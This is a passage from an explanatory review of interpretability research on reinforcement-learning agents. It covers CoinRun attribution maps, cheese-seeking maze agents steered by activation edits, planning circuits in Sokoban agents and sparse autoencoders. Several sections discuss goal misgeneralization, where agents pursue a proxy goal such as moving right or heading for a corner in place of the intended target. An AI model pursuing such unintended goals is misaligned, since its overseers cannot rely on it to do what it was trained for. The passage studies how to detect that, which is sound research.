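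He also distinguished two ways the coin's attribution could fall. The layers below 2b might detect the moved coin less strongly, or the layers above might make less use of the detection. An attribution is an activation multiplied by its average influence on the output, so either change can lower it by the same amount, as in this made-up example.

| Situation | Activation of coin channel | Average influence per unit | Attribution |
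| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin in its usual place | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Moved coin, weaker detection | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Moved coin, weaker use | 4 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

Hilton expected a mixture. Weaker detection is plausible because the detector may have learned to rely partly on the wall next to the coin, which may also be why it mistook scenery beside a wall for a coin. Comparing the coin channel's activation at the coin's position in the two kinds of level would be enough to show whether detection is weaker.

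The 2022 paper avoids the mismatch between game versions because the researchers analysed agents trained on Procgen, but it doesn't separate detection from use. The researchers used the plain gradient to compute attribution back to the pixels rather than to a hidden layer. The final wall received large attribution in both training and test levels, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws did occasionally. The signs of the attributions were often hard to interpret, as Hilton and colleagues had also found, so the researchers looked only at their size. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

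### Why the original maps couldn't settle the matter

In ordinary levels, the coin and the final wall always appear together, so the collinearity described earlier makes it hard to tell what either contributes alone. A network can even give the coin positive attribution in every ordinary frame when the coin makes no difference to its forecast.

Here is a toy network that does this. Let c be the response of a coin detector and w the response of a wall detector, each either 0 or 1 in real frames. The forecast is

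F(c, w) = min(1, w + max(0, c + w − 1))

| In view | c | w | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin and wall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wall only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the game, the forecast depends only on the wall. But integrated gradients turns both detectors up together from 0 to 1, passing through partial responses that never occur in the game. The coin detector has no effect below ½, where c + w − 1 is negative, or above ⅔, where the forecast has already reached its maximum. Between ½ and ⅔, turning up the coin detector raises the forecast, so the method attributes ⅙ of the forecast to the coin and ⅚ to the wall.

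If the coin moves away from the wall, its attribution in this network drops to zero, and the forecast jumps only when the wall appears. Koch, Langosco and the others saw roughly this pattern. Nobody has shown that the CoinRun network works this way, and a coin detector that failed away from the wall would produce a similar pattern. But positive attribution for the coin in ordinary levels is compatible with a critic that tracks only the wall.

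The maps also covered only the forecast, but the policy determines whether the agent goes to the coin. Maps of the action scores would have had a similar problem, because the coin is to the right of the character in every ordinary level. An agent that seeks the coin would therefore make mostly the same moves as one that always moves right.

The structure of the game gives some reason to expect the second kind of agent. The coin is out of view for most of a level, so any successful agent has to learn to travel right without seeing it. If the agent keeps going right when the coin appears, it gets the coin anyway, so learning to steer towards coins would have added little or nothing to its reward. Langosco and colleagues say that moving right also appears easier to learn.

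### Could the tools have predicted the failure?

Hilton and colleagues could at least have used the tools to ask whether the agent relies on coins or long walls. They had found a separate direction for each, and they knew that the two always appear together.

Answering this question would have required frames that show the coin or the wall, but not both. A simple way to make them would have been to edit ordinary frames, painting the coin out at the end of a level or painting one into the middle. A researcher could then record the forecast and the action probabilities. If a coin just behind the character didn't make the agent more likely to move left, that would have been a clear warning that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin. But this test is close to moving the coin in the game, and the prediction would rely much more on the edited frames than on the attribution maps.

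The network's design might have supported part of the prediction without any new frames. Coins never appeared in the left half of the screen during training, so the dense layers' weights for that half would not have been trained to send the agent left toward a coin. One could therefore have guessed that the agent wouldn't turn back after overshooting a coin. It is harder to predict from the design alone what the agent would do about a coin on a ledge ahead of it.

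All of this is easier to see in hindsight. A fairer test would give researchers several agents, some trained with the coin placed randomly in 2% of levels and some without, and ask them to tell the agents apart by analysing the networks on ordinary levels only. The agents might play these levels almost identically, so the researchers would have to rely on what they found inside the networks.

Neel Nanda included the problem in *200 COP in MI*, part of a series of open problems he began publishing in December 2022. He suggested CoinRun as a promising place to start and asked whether building on the OpenAI study's techniques could make it possible to predict the misgeneralization. A search in October 2026 found no published solution for CoinRun, though one may exist.

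The closest work on the same game is *Saliency as causality*, an undated and unfinished draft. It describes a CoinRun agent that has memory, and a second neural network that learned to simulate the game. Because both are neural networks, gradients can run backwards through several time steps and show which earlier observations contributed to a move. In one simulated sequence, a buzzsaw contributed to the agent's jump just before the agent jumped over it.

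The researchers also tested the draft's interpretation by changing the agent's memory. Whenever the memory moved in the direction that represented a buzzsaw, they moved it in the direction for a box, which is safe to land on. They report that the agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often, but the draft has a placeholder instead of the statistics.

This method explains moves, which the maps of the value function couldn't do, so it might be better suited to Nanda's problem. The draft doesn't apply it to a moved coin. Other attempts to find goal misgeneralization inside a network have used maze-solving agents. They include *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) and the LessWrong post *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*.

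## Have later studies explained how such agents choose their actions?

Hilton and colleagues explained what layer 2b detects, but not how the network selects a jump after detecting a buzzsaw. The five layers responsible for that step contain almost nine tenths of the network's parameters. The agent also had no memory, so the study couldn't show how an agent uses what it saw earlier. Later researchers have answered some of these questions, mostly in other games.

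Hilton and colleagues wanted interpretability methods to be scalable, trustworthy, exhaustive and low-cost. Roughly, a method should still work on larger networks, give explanations that are true of the network and leave out as little as possible, and take few resources to use. Their study met the low-cost goal but was not exhaustive, since the agent still avoided many buzzsaws after they removed its buzzsaw channel.

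### A false cheese in a maze

Langosco and colleagues, who moved the coin in CoinRun, also trained agents to find cheese in Procgen mazes. They trained one agent only on mazes where the cheese was in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, this agent sometimes finds it and sometimes heads for the top right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied the inner workings of this agent's network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, about ten times as many parameters as the CoinRun network.

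Mini and colleagues first tried to predict the agent's choice from the maze alone. They used about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which shouldn't matter to an agent that has to walk around walls. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby attracts the agent. But when they repeated the regression on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, this distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

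A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. The researchers compared these channels on the same maze with the cheese in different places, and found 11 that seemed to track the cheese. To test them, they ran the network on a second maze and copied the values of these 11 channels into its run on the first. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The second figure should have been close to zero if the channels contained only the cheese's position.

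They then set a single activation in channel 55, at a position they chose, to 5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

Removing a feature can make an agent play worse, but so can many other kinds of damage. Damage is very unlikely to explain why an agent walks competently to an empty square after a signal is added. Adding a signal also comes closer to testing whether a channel is sufficient to direct the agent.

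The method was only partly reliable. Mini and colleagues measured it by taking the shortest path to the target square and averaging the probabilities of the correct moves along it:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, P averaged 0.647 across target squares when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These averages are not success rates, because reaching a target takes many moves. If each move is right with probability 0.647, the chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%. At 0.695, it is 2.6%. The agent can still reach the target after a wrong turn, but P ignores this. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest to target. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

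The researchers could also make the agent ignore the cheese. They ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and took the difference in activations, which they called the cheese vector. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner attracted the agent to the corner, while subtracting it did nothing. The cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. Subtracting the vector therefore probably hides the cheese at one spot rather than reducing the agent's general interest in cheese.

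The edits needed no retraining, and they worked on a fairly large network that nobody had simplified for the purpose. But the 11 channels are only halfway through the network. The study doesn't explain how the second half combines the positions of the cheese and the walls to pick a move, or how it chooses between the cheese and the corner.

### Tracing a jump back through the game

Researchers can use gradients to trace an output back through a network's layers, but an agent's moves also affect what it sees later, through the game. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about a CoinRun agent with memory, gives the example of an agent that presses a light switch. The move makes the agent's visual units respond, although no connection inside the network links the move to those units. A game program usually has no gradients to follow, so the researchers needed a simulator. They kept the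 agent's weights fixed while they trained the simulator.

Most single units in the agent's memory were hard to interpret, so the researchers looked for directions using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of units that vary most. The 2020 study used NMF to look for directions.

Their main test replaced the buzzsaw direction with the box direction. Like the false cheese, this involved predicting a specific wrong move, which the agent reportedly made. A second test involved chasms with and without an island to land on. According to the draft, replacing the "chasm with island" direction with the "chasm" direction made the agent jump to its death more often, as if it expected an island. That explanation would fit the opposite replacement, so the draft's wording may be reversed.

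The draft gives no statistics for either test, so readers can't tell how much the death rate rose.

The maps also depend on how well the simulator imitates CoinRun. The researchers simplified the task by turning off the game's backgrounds, but the simulated levels still sometimes continued after the agent reached the coin. The simulated agent always took its most likely move, so the simulations exclude the unlucky random choices that caused some of the failures in the 2020 study. The method also takes a fair amount of work, because every new game needs its own simulator, and the researchers thought theirs probably couldn't handle CaveFlyer, a more complex game. The approach is promising, but the draft is weak evidence until someone publishes the numbers.

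### Finding a plan in Sokoban

The most complete explanation of how an agent chooses its moves is for one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The agents in these studies use a 2019 design called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Its memory is a grid that matches the level, so every square has its own activations. The usual version has three layers of 32 channels and runs them three times before each move. The agent learns from reward alone, without being given a model of the game's rules. Even so, it solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move, which suggested that it plans ahead.

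Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read information from activations. One probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off a given square: up, down, left, right or never. It gave each answer k a score

lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of 32 activations at that square and wₖ is a list of weights that the probe learns. A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe had only 160 parameters, so it was unlikely to be solving the puzzle itself. Probes that received the picture of the level instead of the activations did far worse.

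The probes' outputs for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the routes more accurately predicted what it later did.

To test whether the agent followed these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the "never" vector to the activations on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with these vectors and with random vectors of similar size.

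| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | With random vectors | Agent pushes a box along the long route | With random vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes' vectors clearly did better, but random vectors often worked too. For the agent's own route, the random vectors' success rates had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points, so some of them must have redirected the agent quite often. The agent's behavior in these levels may be fairly easy to disturb.

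Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried to change individual steps of the agent's plan on difficult levels. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100 (F1 combines false alarms and misses). Editing the activations to change the predicted direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The probe for the agent's own direction scored 72.3, but editing that direction worked in only 7.1% of cases. Information that a probe can detect easily may therefore have little effect on the agent's next move.

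Some of these edits were meant to produce moves that would have trapped a box, and the agent tended not to make them. The researchers therefore also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked. The rates rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent, still far below the rates for walking in Bush and colleagues' hand-built levels, where both routes led to a solution.

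They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles before committing to a plan. Its plan changed 60% faster while it was circling than at other times, so the agent seems to circle to gain time for planning.

### From plan to move

In the group's later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the network's memory and found, without needing probes, that many of them represent a direction of movement. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box right from there. The table gives the size of each group of channels and how often editing that group made the agent take a different move the researchers had chosen.

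| What the channels represent | Number | Successful edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future box moves | 20 | 86.3% |
| Future agent moves | 10 | 53.2% |
| Several directions combined | 29 | not reported |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next move, at every square | 4 | 99.7% |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 | not reported |
| Unknown | 21 | not reported |

The score for future agent moves is lower because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was pushing one.

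The researchers then read the weights that connect the channels, and pieced together how the network builds a plan:

1. Weights that read the picture activate direction channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Other weights extend these short paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a path. The negative values can also spread back along the path and erase it.
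4. If two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.
5. The next-move channels pick out the direction at the agent's square, and the final layers turn it into an action.

In a simplified example, a row of five squares has a box on the first and a target on the fifth. "Box right" is first active at squares 1 and 4. One round of extension spreads it from square 1 to square 2 and from square 4 to square 3. This completes the path, so the agent can push the box right four times.

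The network usually completes a short path before a long one, so it tends to choose the short path without comparing their lengths. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. In a level with two equally good routes, they also cut the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both plans stayed active. They then tested the agent, which had trained only on 10 by 10 levels, on a 40 by 40 level. Long paths tended to fade, so they multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, and the agent solved the level.

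They also included a size-matched comparison, which the CoinRun edits lacked. Erasing the information carried over from the previous step in the 59 channels for future movement lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't due to the number of channels.

The group's two papers describe the algorithm differently. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search, meaning it doesn't generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value. They had looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. The 2025 paper describes competing plans and a mechanism for choosing between them, and calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that pursues a goal through its own internal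 reasoning. But the competing activations are an unusual kind of value, because they don't reflect the 0.1-point penalty the agent received for each step in training. The evidence for the mechanism is strong, but whether to call it search depends on what counts as evaluating a plan.

Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to explaining how an agent chooses its actions. It is also the most trustworthy, because Taufeeque and colleagues used their explanation to change the agent's behaviour in several specific ways and found the same main mechanisms in four other trained networks. The explanation is incomplete, since they couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels and describe the network as only partially reverse-engineered. Inspecting every channel by hand takes a lot of work.

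Sokoban agents may be unusually easy to interpret, because each square of the level is a single pixel in the image and has its own place in the network's memory. In CoinRun, the view scrolls, and most of the processing after layer 2b happens in dense layers, which don't preserve the screen's layout. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different design, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

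### More directions than channels

Reading single channels fails under superposition, which *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes as the normal situation in networks that control robots. NMF doesn't help much, because researchers use it to describe a layer with fewer directions than it has channels. Sparse autoencoders, which Colin and colleagues used on image networks, learn many more. They turn a layer's activations h into a list of features z and then rebuild h from them:

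z = TopK(ReLU(W₁(h − b) + c))

ĥ = W₂z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the K largest values. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b and c to bring ĥ close to h. Each column of W₂ is a direction, like a row of H in NMF. In the earlier example of three objects sharing two channels, an autoencoder with K = 1 would need a third direction, (1, 1), for the enemy.

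Most research on sparse autoencoders concerns language models, where *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early success. DuPlessie, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, tried the method on a DQN agent that plays Ms. Pacman. A DQN estimates the future reward of each action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The autoencoder took the 512 units of the agent's last hidden layer as input and had 2,048 features, with 50 active at a time.

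One feature was active in 1.05% of frames, consistently when the player was moving left along the bottom of the screen. Only one set of weights lies between this layer and the output, so DuPlessie could directly calculate the feature's effect on every action. It pushed the agent towards going up or continuing left and away from turning back. This connects a recognisable situation to a choice of move, which the CoinRun maps didn't do, but it doesn't explain how the earlier layers detected the situation.

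About 80% of the features were never active in 1,000 games. The remaining 410 or so are fewer than the 512 units whose activity the autoencoder was supposed to separate into features. Because 50 features are active at a time, the remaining ones are each active in about 12% of frames on average, and DuPlessie considers features that are active in more than 10% unlikely to be interpretable. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) again reports interpretable features alongside many dead ones, and concludes that the method needs more adaptation to this kind of network.

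Other recent work has tried to make the labels less subjective. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent that sorts shapes into buckets. The researchers define concepts in advance, such as the chosen shape, and measure how precisely each feature matches them:

precision = P(concept present | feature active)

By this measure, the CoinRun agent's "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" direction would score badly as a buzzsaw detector if it were mostly active on bare platforms. But someone has to think of the right concept before testing for it.

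*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-Based Multi-Agent* applied sparse autoencoders to 114 gigabytes of training records from language models that played the strategy game Diplomacy. The features revealed role-playing, garbled output and switches between languages. A language model that summarised the records was better at finding strategic behaviour and bugs in the game environment. Adding the discovered features to an untrained agent's instructions improved its performance by 14.2%. Analysing training records in this way shows what the players did, but not how a network computes its next move.

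Sparse autoencoders have scaled well in language models, and by mid-2024 researchers had applied them to networks with billions of parameters. It is less certain that their features can be trusted. The features come from a second trained network, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) warns that they may not be a complete list. Barez and colleagues say the method's known problems include duplicate features and features that change with the random seed used in training. They also consider it an open question how well interpretability methods transfer to networks other than transformers, the design behind most language models. The CoinRun, maze and Sokoban agents all use convolutional networks.
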